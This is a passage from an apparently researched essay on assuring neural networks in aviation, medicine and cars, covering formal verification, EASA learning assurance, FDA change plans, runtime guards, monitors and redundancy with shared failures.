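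The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Their makers kept them small so that verifiers might be able to handle them. The allowed change to each colour value was 1/255, the smallest possible step.

The benchmark of sentence classifiers comes closest to language models. One of its two networks recognises when people ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. Researchers reworded each sentence, used a language model called Sentence-BERT to convert the rewordings to lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around them. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in each box. It succeeded for 418 of the 1,080 boxes, and the other 662 contained counterexamples.

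The proofs cover only the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT, which does most of the interpretation of the sentence. A counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. Such a classifier could still be useful as a filter in front of a chatbot, but a proof about it would guarantee little about the chatbot's answers.

Memory also limits the verification of larger models in practice. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 outputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier has stored any bounds. By dividing the weights between two graphics processors, they reduced peak memory by 34–39% for wide networks without changing the bounds, but this doesn't reduce the number of splits. Recurrent networks, which process sequences of any length, also face a theoretical limit. Bollig includes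 a proof that some basic questions about them are undecidable, so no program can answer those questions correctly in every case.

None of these results is close to a proof about how a current language model behaves in conversation. Even with a much faster verifier, someone would still have to define a harmful answer precisely enough for the program to detect one.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying formal guarantees to advanced AI. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute promise.

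A small medical example shows what this involves. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, trained a network to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration gets too high. Their world model treats the body as a single volume that absorbs and removes the drug at fixed rates, and their specification is that the concentration never exceeds a limit L. They reduced this to a condition on each dose:

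c + r × f(c) ≤ L, for every concentration c up to L.

Here f(c) is the dose that the network outputs, and r is the most that one unit of the drug can raise the concentration. If the condition holds, the concentration stays within the limit after the first dose. By the next dose, the concentration from earlier doses is past its peak and can only fall, so the same argument applies to every later dose. Sirman and colleagues used a network verifier to check the condition and the proof assistant Rocq to prove that it is sufficient. The Rocq proof assumes that the verifier's result is correct, so a bug in the verifier could undermine the proof.

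The main objection to the programme is that it moves the risk from the network to the world model and the specification. Suppose the limit is 20 mg per litre, the patient is at 8, and in the model each 100 mg raises the concentration by at most 1.5. The network is then allowed to order 800 mg. If the drug spreads through a volume a third smaller than the model assumes, each 100 mg raises the concentration by 2.25, and the patient reaches 26, an overdose, even though the proof contains no error. The model also assumes an oral dose, but hospitals give vancomycin through a drip for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. Sirman and colleagues say they simplified the model to make the proof manageable.

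Defenders can reply that the assumptions are at least written down, so a pharmacologist can read the model and find these faults, which nobody could do with the weights. The developer can also prove the condition for a range of patients. But to allow for the smaller volume, the network would have to order no more than 533 mg at a concentration of 8. A patient with the expected volume would then reach a concentration of only 16, which may be too low to cure the infection. A monitor can also compare the measured concentration with the prediction and alert a nurse when they diverge.

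This reply is convincing for an infusion pump or an aircraft's controls, where engineers have measured the physics and can state how far their models may be wrong. It is much weaker for a general assistant, because nobody has a mathematical model of how advice will affect its reader or what the reader will do next. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI will help people write better models and specifications. Vibecheck suggests that AI can already speed up work on the verifier, but the verifier wasn't the weakest part in the vancomycin example.

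### What proofs add to the fourth premise

The fourth premise is that no other evidence yet fills the gap left by testing. For a small network with a few physical inputs, a proof can fill part of that gap by showing that the network follows a precise rule. Suppose an assessor examines a proof that the roll-hold network never sets a target of more than 30 degrees, and puts the chance that the verifier has a bug or that the proof doesn't match the installed code at 1%. The assessor is then 99% sure that the network never breaks the rule, a claim that no practical amount of testing could support.

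The manufacturer still has to show that the sensors work, that the rule is right, and that the aircraft is safe when the network follows the rule. Conventional software requires the same checks. The premise is therefore too strong if it covers every network, and small controllers are the most likely exceptions.

Current proofs about perception networks concern small changes to particular images, so a developer who wants to know how often a detector will miss a pedestrian still has to estimate the rate from samples.

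## Approving the development process and later changes

When neither tests nor proofs can establish whether a product is safe, an authority can demand evidence of how the manufacturer made it, an approach called process assurance. Makers of injectable drugs depend on it because testing a vial for bacteria destroys the vial. Testing a sample doesn't help much, because if one vial in a hundred is contaminated, twenty vials from the batch will all be clean 82% of the time.

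Manufacturers therefore control the sterilising. Steam at 121 °C kills about 90% of a hardy test organism every 1.5 minutes. A vial that starts with 1,000 of these organisms needs 13.5 minutes, or nine such periods, to bring the expected number of survivors down to

1,000 × (1/10)⁹ = 1/1,000,000.

Nobody could confirm that figure by testing vials. Inspectors accept the steriliser's temperature record because scientists have measured how the number of surviving microbes depends on heat and time.

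Approval of aircraft software also depends heavily on how the developers worked, but no similar law predicts how many faults an extra review will remove. EASA is now extending this approach, called process assurance, to neural networks, where there is much less experience.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped cycle

EASA's version, learning assurance, extends development assurance to cover errors in the learning process. It is meant to show that the network meets its requirements and handles new or slightly altered inputs. Aviation Today (2021) quoted an early EASA paper that proposed shifting assurance towards the data and the learning.

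Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to design and code, and the right side runs up from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. In a joint project that ended in 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software, added a second dip for the data and the training, which turned the V into a W. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) examined the later steps more closely, using a network that spots other aircraft in camera images. The table applies the whole cycle to a network of that kind.

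| Step | What the developer does | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | States how far away the network must spot a light aircraft, in which conditions, and how accurate the image labels must be | Reviewed requirements for the function and the data |
| Data management | Collects, labels and cleans images, then splits them into training, validation and test sets | A trail from each image back to its source |
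| Learning process management | Chooses the kind of network, the loss, the hyperparameters and the scores that count as acceptable | The choices and the reasons for them |
| Training | Trains candidates, compares them on the validation set, adjusts and repeats | Training curves and validation scores |
| Verification of the trained network | Runs the chosen network on the test set, and tries sensor noise, fog and rare cases | Test results and a fixed description of the network |
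| Implementation | Converts the network into a form that the aircraft's computer can run | A list of conversions and their effects |
| Verification on the target hardware | Repeats the tests on the aircraft's computer | Any differences from the earlier results |
| Independent data and learning verification | Confirms that the data covered the operational design domain and that no check is missing | The completed checks |

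Ordinary system engineering comes before and after these steps. For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test set to share no examples with the training and validation sets. That rule is too weak for video, because successive frames are almost identical. A careful developer would keep all the frames from a flight in the same set.

The conversion step matters because developers train networks on more powerful computers than an aircraft carries. To save memory, they may round each weight to one of 256 values. If the weights run from −1 to 1, the values are about 0.0078 apart, and a weight of 0.33 becomes roughly 0.3294. Thousands of such changes could move the network's score for a distant aircraft from just above the alarm threshold to just below it. EASA therefore requires developers to assess, as part of training and before the final tests, any rounding that may change the network's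 behaviour. They must then check that the installed version has kept the properties they verified. EASA also says that graphics processors will need hardware guidance that doesn't yet exist.

EASA won't currently accept a network that keeps learning in service, because the aircraft would soon be flying with untested weights.

### What developers must record about tuning

Tuning takes place in the third and fourth steps. The developer documents the hyperparameters and how they are set, the method for choosing starting weights, the link between the loss and the required performance, and the hardware and software used for training. The developer then documents the training curves and validation scores. EASA also expects evidence that the developer can reproduce the training, and an analysis of how much the result depends on factors such as the random starting weights, the tuning itself and small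 changes to the data. This analysis could reveal differences like those among the ResNet-50 copies if someone thought to test the right conditions.

None of these records has to show how the hyperparameters relate to the aircraft's requirements. Learning assurance therefore allows developers to choose hyperparameters by score, and is meant to make that selection trustworthy.

The test set needs the most protection. If the final test reveals that the network misses aircraft against snowy mountains, the developer might add snow scenes to the training data and train again. EASA warns that retraining after the final test may invalidate the test set and force the developer to collect a new one. Cima and colleagues would normally let developers run only one trained network on the test set, and they say that developers who test several must carefully control how they do so.

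Using AI agents to tune networks also raises the question of whether the agents need approval. In a paper for a 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need its own approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. By that reasoning, a developer could let an unapproved agent tune the roll-hold network and then prove that the result stays within the 30-degree limit. Nobody can fully verify a network that spots aircraft, so how the agent works would matter much more there.

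EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the network could perform in service than in development. One of the formulas it offers depends only on the training data and the kind of network:

gap < √((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N).

N is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of examples that networks of the chosen kind can label in every possible yes-or-no combination. If d and N are both one million and δ is 1%, the limit allows a gap of up to 83 percentage points. Lowering the limit to one point would take about 124 billion training images. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks and accepts limits based on testing in the meantime. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 23,000 fresh test images are enough for a margin of one point with 99% confidence.

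So even with a perfect record of the training data, this formula gives almost no useful guarantee. The guarantee comes from the test, and the process records mainly help show that the test was fair.

### Aviation rules in December 2026

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics, and apply to systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt these rules to particular fields of aviation.

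In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also explores operations with no person present. The concept paper is guidance for applicants and isn't binding.

ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, is meant to supply the detailed method, much as DO-178C does for conventional software, but it hasn't been published yet. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and a June 2026 publication target was missed. EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The first issue is due to cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up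 to level C.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) report that the committee, which includes regulators, had not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. EASA will initially refuse applications with learned components at those levels. The three engineers work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would benefit from easier approval, so they are unlikely to have overstated the limits.

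The FAA has started from individual applications. Its main example is a small network from Collins that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot in place of a slower conventional algorithm. The function is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, the data, the training procedure with its parameter choices, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed in writing on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. This was a favourable first case because the conventional algorithm could supply the right answer for as many test inputs as Collins wanted, whereas no such algorithm exists for spotting aircraft in images.

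Bezzecchi and colleagues also report the FAA's concern that the draft standard concentrates on the development process rather than on the network installed in the aircraft. The FAA expects developers to write requirements for measurable characteristics of that network, such as its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, and how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. For the altitude adviser, a developer might have to show how much the suggested altitude changes when the reported wind changes by one knot. EASA's objectives include similar tests, so the two authorities differ mainly in how much weight they give these tests.

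### Road vehicles, safety cases and the EU AI Act

For cars, the closest equivalent is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It covers safety requirements, data, training, verification and monitoring in use, and supplements ISO 26262. It is a "publicly available specification", a preliminary standard with no legal force of its own. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so a pedestrian detector can go on sale in the United States without any authority reviewing how its developers trained it.

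ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an assurance argument. In 2021, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building one. Its six stages run from defining the component's role to deploying it, much like the W. At each stage, the developer adds to a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For a pedestrian detector, the developer would have to explain why the images represent the roads where the car will drive, and why the miss rate is low enough for the car to stop in time. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C often left such reasons unstated.

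A written safety argument can still be flawed. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires risk management, data governance, technical records and human oversight for high-risk systems. Under the original timetable, these duties would apply from August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. For aircraft and cars, the Act's requirements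 enter through each sector's own rules instead. EASA is doing this for aviation through NPA 2025-07.

### Updating an approved medical device

A process record describes one version of a network, but developers usually want to improve the network after approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that in aviation, even a change to the computer that runs the network requires a new analysis of which checks the developer must repeat. Medical regulators have done the most to let manufacturers arrange updates in advance.

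The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a device in advance through predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing each one, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA approves it, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application, as long as the device keeps the same intended use.

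One example in the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on learning software is an intensive care program that sounds an alarm when a patient's heart, blood pressure and oxygen signals suggest that the patient is becoming unstable. Suppose the approved version catches 92% of these episodes and gives four false alarms per bed each day. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the network on new recordings from the same monitors. The manufacturer may release the new version if false alarms fall and the lower end of the 95% interval for the share of episodes caught on fresh test data stays above 90%.

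The retrained version catches 1,850 of 2,000 new episodes, or 92.5%, and gives 2.5 false alarms per day. The lower end of the interval is

92.5% − 1.96 × √(0.925 × 0.075 / 2,000) ≈ 91.3%,

so the manufacturer may release it. If the test had included only 200 episodes and the network had caught 185, the share would also be 92.5%, but the lower end would be about 89% and the release would break the plan.

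Suppose the new network can also predict many episodes 15 minutes before they begin. The manufacturer may not add an early warning under this plan, however well it works. It has to submit a new application, because nurses would be acting on a prediction about a patient who still seems stable, and the FDA has not reviewed the risks of that use.

Plans like this also have to prevent a slow decline in performance. If each version may be one point worse than the one before, ten permitted updates could reduce 92% to 82%. In simulations by Feng, Emerson and Simon, reported in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2021), performance regularly declined gradually under simple approval policies that didn't control the overall error rate, while policies that did control it limited the decline and still let most useful updates through. Comparing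 each version with the original, as the 90% limit does here, also helps. Reusing one test set for every update would bring back the problem of tuning to the test.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,247 entries in July 2025, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This often requires no new clinical trial. *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) reports a search for published clinical evidence on 521 authorised devices. The search found none for 226 of them, or 43%, and only 22 had been through a randomised trial.

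In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Patel and colleagues found that 60 of 950 devices authorised by November 2024 had been recalled a total of 182 times, most often for wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation.

These numbers are a reason to ask for better clinical testing, but they are weak evidence about whether the networks themselves were at fault. A recall may concern an ordinary software bug or a faulty scanner, and may involve only a software correction. Clinical validation is also uncommon among devices that manufacturers haven't recalled, and devices that few hospitals use may have unreported faults. The recalls show that some serious errors get past the FDA's review. Regulators can tolerate such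 errors more easily in medicine than in flight control, because a hospital can switch off a faulty X-ray reader and go back to relying on its radiologists.

### Whether a good process makes a reliable product

A long-standing objection to process assurance is that a developer can follow every rule and still produce a bad product. Some evidence suggests that extra process effort can make little difference. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (Andy German, 2003) describes a check of code for a military transport aircraft. Suppliers had already developed the code to DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. The analysts found no discernible difference in the number of anomalies between level A and level B software, although level A requires more work. About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications.

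Defenders of process assurance can point to a very good service record. No fatal airliner crash is known to have resulted from airborne code that failed to meet its requirements. If the world's airliners averaged 40 million flight hours a year over 25 years, that record covers a billion hours. By the rule of three, the rate of crashes from such coding errors would then be below about three per billion hours for all the software on board combined.

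The known failures have mostly come from requirements. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. A faulty unit had sent spikes of false data about the angle of the airflow. The flight control computers worked as their designers had specified, but the specified algorithm couldn't handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Australian investigators found no other known case in 28 million flight hours of the A330 and A340. The flight control function on the 737 MAX likewise acted on a single faulty sensor because its design allowed it to.

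How much of the record is due to DO-178C and its predecessors is less clear. The computer scientist John Rushby argued in *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software* (2011) that the approach seemed to work but that nobody knew quite why. Cautious designs, experienced teams, backup systems and the slow pace of change that Downer describes may also have contributed. Still, the method's decades of good results are strong evidence for an authority deciding whether to approve the next conventional autopilot, even if some of its steps turn out to be unnecessary.

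That record applies only partly to learned components. It covers the ordinary code that multiplies weights and passes results to other systems, since developers can write and check that code as before. But the reviews behind the record examine the content of a program. When a reviewer reads an autopilot's code and finds the 30-degree limit, the review is evidence about that particular program, whereas documentation of data collection and training describes every network that the same procedure could have produced. The fifty copies of ResNet-50 could have had identical documentation, apart from the random seed, and their accuracy on pixelated images still varied widely, so an inspector could not have identified the better copies from that documentation.

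EASA's learning assurance also includes tests of the finished network for stability, robustness and performance, which makes it much better than a scheme based on paperwork alone. But those tests can't establish a failure rate near one per billion hours, and the records around them don't supply the missing evidence. The requirements are also weaker for a network that interprets images, and faulty requirements already caused most of the problems in conventional avionics.

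Process evidence is more useful when there is a proof. If a developer has proved that the roll-hold network never sets a target above 30 degrees, careful records can show that the proof was about the right weights and that converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer didn't invalidate it. Without a proof for an aircraft-spotting network, the same records can only connect the network to its test results.

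For networks of that second kind, the fourth premise therefore still holds. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a systematic review that concluded that no single certification method is sufficient at every level of criticality. The authorities' current limits are consistent with that conclusion, although a refusal to approve level A and B networks today doesn't prove that nobody will ever find enough evidence.

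Service experience at levels C and D could eventually show how well learning assurance predicts reliability. If twenty networks developed with learning assurance all turned out to meet the level C target, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give the next one about a 95% chance of meeting it too. Those twenty successes would be very weak evidence that a network could meet the level A target, which is ten thousand times stricter.

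## Building a safe system around an untrusted network

If a manufacturer can't show that a network is reliable enough for a critical function, it can try to show that the aircraft or car stays safe when the network is wrong. The simplest protection is an output limit. In the roll-hold autopilot, two lines of ordinary code after the network could replace any target above 30 degrees with 30 and any target below −30 with −30. An inspector can read those lines, and nobody has to prove anything about the weights. But the limit doesn't help if the network outputs a target of 25 degrees to the left when the aircraft is leaning 25 degrees to the right, because both angles are within the limit.

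### A simple fallback and a switch

Runtime assurance covers a wider range of errors. A trusted component monitors the system during use and takes over when necessary. In the Simplex architecture, a well-known form of runtime assurance, an advanced controller normally runs the system, and a switch can transfer control to a simple fallback controller. Engineers verify the fallback and the switch but not the advanced controller.

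Suppose a network flies a delivery drone that must never cross a certain boundary. The drone's top speed is 20 metres per second, and the fallback brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so it stops the drone within

20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres.

If the switch checks the position every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, the drone can travel another 12 metres before it starts to slow down. The switch must therefore hand over control at least 62 metres from the boundary. This calculation doesn't depend on the network, so the drone couldn't cross the boundary even if the network always steered straight at it. The manufacturer still has to show that the position sensor is accurate, that the brakes work in a strong tailwind, and that a drone hovering near the boundary is harmless.

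Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, used a similar division for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. A large network interprets the picture and the instruction and sends a short list of numbers to a small network, which chooses the robot's movement. In the indoor task, the small network also receives eleven distance readings from a laser scanner. It has only two layers of 32 neurons, so a verification program can analyse it. The safety rule has to hold for every list of numbers the large network could send, so the robot must avoid hitting anything the scanner has measured even if the large network misreads the picture.

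The program couldn't certify the small network for all inputs, so Corsi and colleagues added a shield for the remaining ones. The shield checks each movement and replaces unsafe ones. The shielded robots broke no safety rule in three simulated tasks. The guarantee is statistical, because the program shows only that, with high probability, very little of the certified region is unsafe. Shields also take time to check every movement, and the safe replacement may be a poor move for the task.

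Engineers can sometimes correct a network instead of overruling it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes collision-avoidance networks that compress a large table of correct advice. The developers ran each network on every entry in the table and stored the entries it got wrong in a second, smaller table. In the best designs, the network got at most 3% of entries wrong. During flight, the system checks the second table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The system therefore gives the right advice for every entry in the original table, however bad the network is, though a worse network needs a larger second table.

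The check covers only the tabulated points, not the situations between them. The method also needs a complete table of right answers, which nobody has for camera images.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's case for guards

The best-known defence of this strategy is *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), by Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International. They argue that testing is never enough for a critical system. Engineers must also know how the system works, how it fails, and why it has the properties that safety depends on. Engineers can know this about conventional software but not about a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers should treat the network as an untrusted black box and check it from outside while it runs.

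They contrast "safe AI" with "safe use of AI" and think too much effort goes into the first. They also want defence in depth, so that no single failure can cause an accident. Their case is very strong for a drone near a boundary, because the guard is a few lines of code about distance and speed, and engineers have decades of experience verifying such code.

This approach is weaker for perception, as its advocates recognise. A guard for a pedestrian detector has to detect pedestrians itself, which conventional software does badly, so the guard may need its own network. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the system then still requires some trust in learned components. They look for ways to reduce that trust, such as making the guard as different as possible from the network it checks. People who want to improve the network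 itself therefore have a good reply in these cases, because the developer of a guard that is also a network faces the same problems with testing and proof.

### Monitors for images

A fallback helps only if something triggers it in time. A distance measurement is enough to trigger the drone's fallback, but no single measurement shows that a network has misread an image. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguished three kinds of monitor in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, and built one of each for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing.

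| What the monitor checks | How it works for the runway network | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Other sensors show whether the aircraft is 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, leaning no more than 10 degrees, and so on | Fog, if no sensor measures visibility |
| Unfamiliar images | Software compares the brightness, colour saturation, edges and randomness of the image with the training images | A strange object in a picture with ordinary light and colour |
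| The network's internal values | Software checks whether values near the output lie in the ranges recorded for correct detections | A wrong detection with ordinary internal values |

The first kind is the easiest to certify because it consists of written rules. These rules can also reveal when data is poorly suited to its purpose. Dario and colleagues applied them to the 12,212 training images of a public runway dataset, found that only 64% complied, and trained their network on those images alone.

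Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for Britain's defence laboratory, likewise use separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. The developer then has to show why the guards are sufficient together.

To judge a monitor, a developer has to count both the errors it misses and the correct outputs it rejects, because a monitor that rejected every image would let no errors through but would make the network useless. Suppose a network is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, and a monitor rejects 40 of those along with 95 of the 950 correct ones. The monitor has blocked 40 errors and let 10 through, and the system has lost a tenth of its correct outputs. Dario and colleagues call these measures safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

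### How well detectors work when false alarms must be rare

Recent measurements show how hard it is to keep both false alarms and missed detections low. *RAPT* (2026) introduces a detector that warns when a humanoid robot is in an unfamiliar situation. In a simulated comparison, its developers set each detector to raise a false alarm in 0.5% of normal episodes, then measured the share of abnormal episodes it caught. RAPT caught 34 percentage points more than the strongest rival, so that rival missed at least 34% of the abnormal episodes.

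Several of the rivals had separated normal from abnormal episodes reasonably well on a measure that covers all possible alarm thresholds, but a developer who has to keep false alarms rare can't rely on such a score. Speed can also be a problem. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), which tested publicly available tools, found that checking images in real time may mean accepting only modest accuracy.

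Some monitors have a mathematical guarantee that limits false alarms. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses one for robots. Suppose a developer records the highest uncertainty score in each of 99 successful runs and sets the alarm to go off above the 95th smallest. The chance of a false alarm in another successful run of the same kind is then at most 5%. But the guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar conditions, where the developer needs the monitor most, and it sets no minimum for the share of real failures the monitor will catch.

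False alarms can cancel the benefit of a monitor. Suppose a self-driving car's network makes a dangerous error on one motorway trip in 100,000. A monitor catches 90% of these errors and stops the car in its lane, but it also does so needlessly on 1% of trips. If one such stop in 1,000 leads to another vehicle hitting the car from behind, the needless stops cause

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 crash per 100,000 trips.

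The monitor prevents 0.9 dangerous errors over the same number of trips, so the car is probably no safer than before. A gentler fallback, such as pulling over to the hard shoulder, would help. Fewer false alarms would also help, but a monitor that raised fewer would probably miss more errors.

Detectors are also useful over longer periods. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reviews methods that track gradual changes across many inputs. An airline could use them to notice that the pictures from one aircraft are slowly becoming blurred, and then clean or replace the camera.

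### Checking the output against the shape of a runway

Where engineers know some facts about the scene for certain, they can check the network's output against them. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that aircraft use to detect faulty GPS signals. A neural network marks known points on the runway, such as its corners, and estimates how uncertain each mark is. A conventional program finds the aircraft position and orientation that fit the marks best, then calculates where the points should appear from there. If the marks are too far from those places, given their estimated uncertainty, the program rejects them.

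The four corners of the runway give eight numbers, a horizontal and a vertical coordinate for each. Calculating the aircraft's position and orientation takes six, which leaves two for the check. If the network puts one corner far out of place, no position and orientation will fit all four, and the program can detect the error. If the network marks the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions, the check passes.

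Valentin and colleagues added this check because they didn't trust the network's uncertainty estimates in unfamiliar conditions, where a network can be very confident and badly wrong. The check still uses those estimates, but combines them with the surveyed shape of the runway, which doesn't depend on the training data.

### A runway system at the strictest level

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Saswata Paul and colleagues at GE, written for the FAA, July 2026) analyses a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft's nose pointing along the centre of the runway after touchdown, for instance when the pilots are incapacitated. An error in this system could destroy the aircraft. Cameras on the nose and each wing feed three separate channels. In each channel, a filter is meant to block images unlike the training data, and a small network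 estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline. The flight management computer compares the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

Paul and colleagues began with a hazard assessment. The system can fail by giving no steering or wrong steering, and they classified both as catastrophic. They then traced these failures to the networks. Slight noise or tilt in an image could produce a wrong position. A recalibrated camera could produce images that the filter blocks, so the channel gives no position.

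A filter therefore trades one failure for another. This is a good trade if one camera is dirty and the other two still work. But if fog makes all three filters block their images, the aircraft loses its steering, which the assessment also counts as catastrophic.

The data and network come from earlier research at Stanford. Researchers there recorded a simulated Cessna on one simulated runway, taking one picture per second from a camera on the right wing. They cropped each picture and reduced it to an 8-by-16-pixel grey image, partly to keep the network simple enough for a verification program. With 128 inputs and layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons, the network has only about 2,300 weights.

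Paul and colleagues compared five versions, four trained for a single condition and one trained on all 179,327 images. The table shows the loss on test images. This loss combines the squared errors in distance and angle, so it can't be read in metres.

| Training images | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
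| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The version trained on all conditions is clearly the best choice, with a loss of about 3 by day and 16 at night. A quarter of its training images were taken at night, so a shortage of night images probably doesn't fully explain the higher loss at night. A filter that compares new images with the training data would be unlikely to block night images, because the training data contains similar ones.

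### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Paul and colleagues organised their safety argument around three "overarching properties". The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as an alternative for software that existing standards don't suit. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people want. Correctness means that the product behaves as specified in all foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the product not needed for the specified behaviour has no unacceptable effect.

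Innocuity is the hardest to show for a network, because nobody can pick out the weights that serve no requirement. Paul and colleagues therefore replaced the search for unneeded parts with a search for dangerous behaviour. The developer has to identify every way the network component could contribute to an accident, then address each one with a requirement on the component or on the equipment that receives its output.

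| Property | What the study provides | What it assumes or leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Example requirements and images of one simulated runway | That the requirements are complete and the data match all foreseeable conditions |
| Correctness | Losses on 26,396 test images | An acceptable error, separate data for the final check, and tests on the aircraft's computer |
| Innocuity | Two example failures of the network, and a rule for when the channels disagree | That the list of failures is complete, the filter works, and the flight computer handles wrong outputs safely |

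The example requirements cover the angle to the centreline but not the distance from it, and they set no limit on the error. There are no images from the nose or the left wing. The argument also assumes that other engineers will verify the image processing that comes before the network and the flight computer that comes after it. Paul and colleagues present the study as a test of the form of the argument, and examples are enough for that purpose. They acknowledge that it is hard to prove that all the failures have been found. They also leave open how to define an abnormal image for the filter, how to measure whether data are representative, and how to quantify a network's probability of failure.

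These gaps cover most of what a certifier would need. The study makes the missing evidence easier to identify because it places each assumption in the argument, but it doesn't show how to get that evidence.

### Three cameras and shared failures

The runway design relies on redundancy to catch wrong positions that the filters let through. Suppose each channel is dangerously wrong on one landing in 1,000, and the system fails when at least two of the three are wrong together. If the channels fail independently, the probability is about

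3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that affects all three. Shared failures then happen on 1 landing in 10,000, and the other failures add about 2 in a million. The system fails about a tenth as often as a single channel, but more than thirty times as often as in the first calculation. Adding a fourth or fifth camera would hardly help, because the shared failures would remain.

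Nobody has to install the same fault in each channel for this to happen. Say that the networks never fail by day, fail on 1 landing in 100 at night, and that a tenth of landings are at night. Each network still fails on 1 landing in 1,000 overall. Even if their failures on any given night are independent, two or more fail together on about

1/10 × 3 × (1/100)² = 30 in a million

landings, ten times the original figure. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026), a case study of a satellite catalogue, traces this idea to theoretical work from the 1980s. Some inputs are hard for every version of a program, so the versions fail together however separately people wrote them. In the catalogue itself, two supposedly independent checks used the same set of constants, so they could never disagree about a mistake in it.

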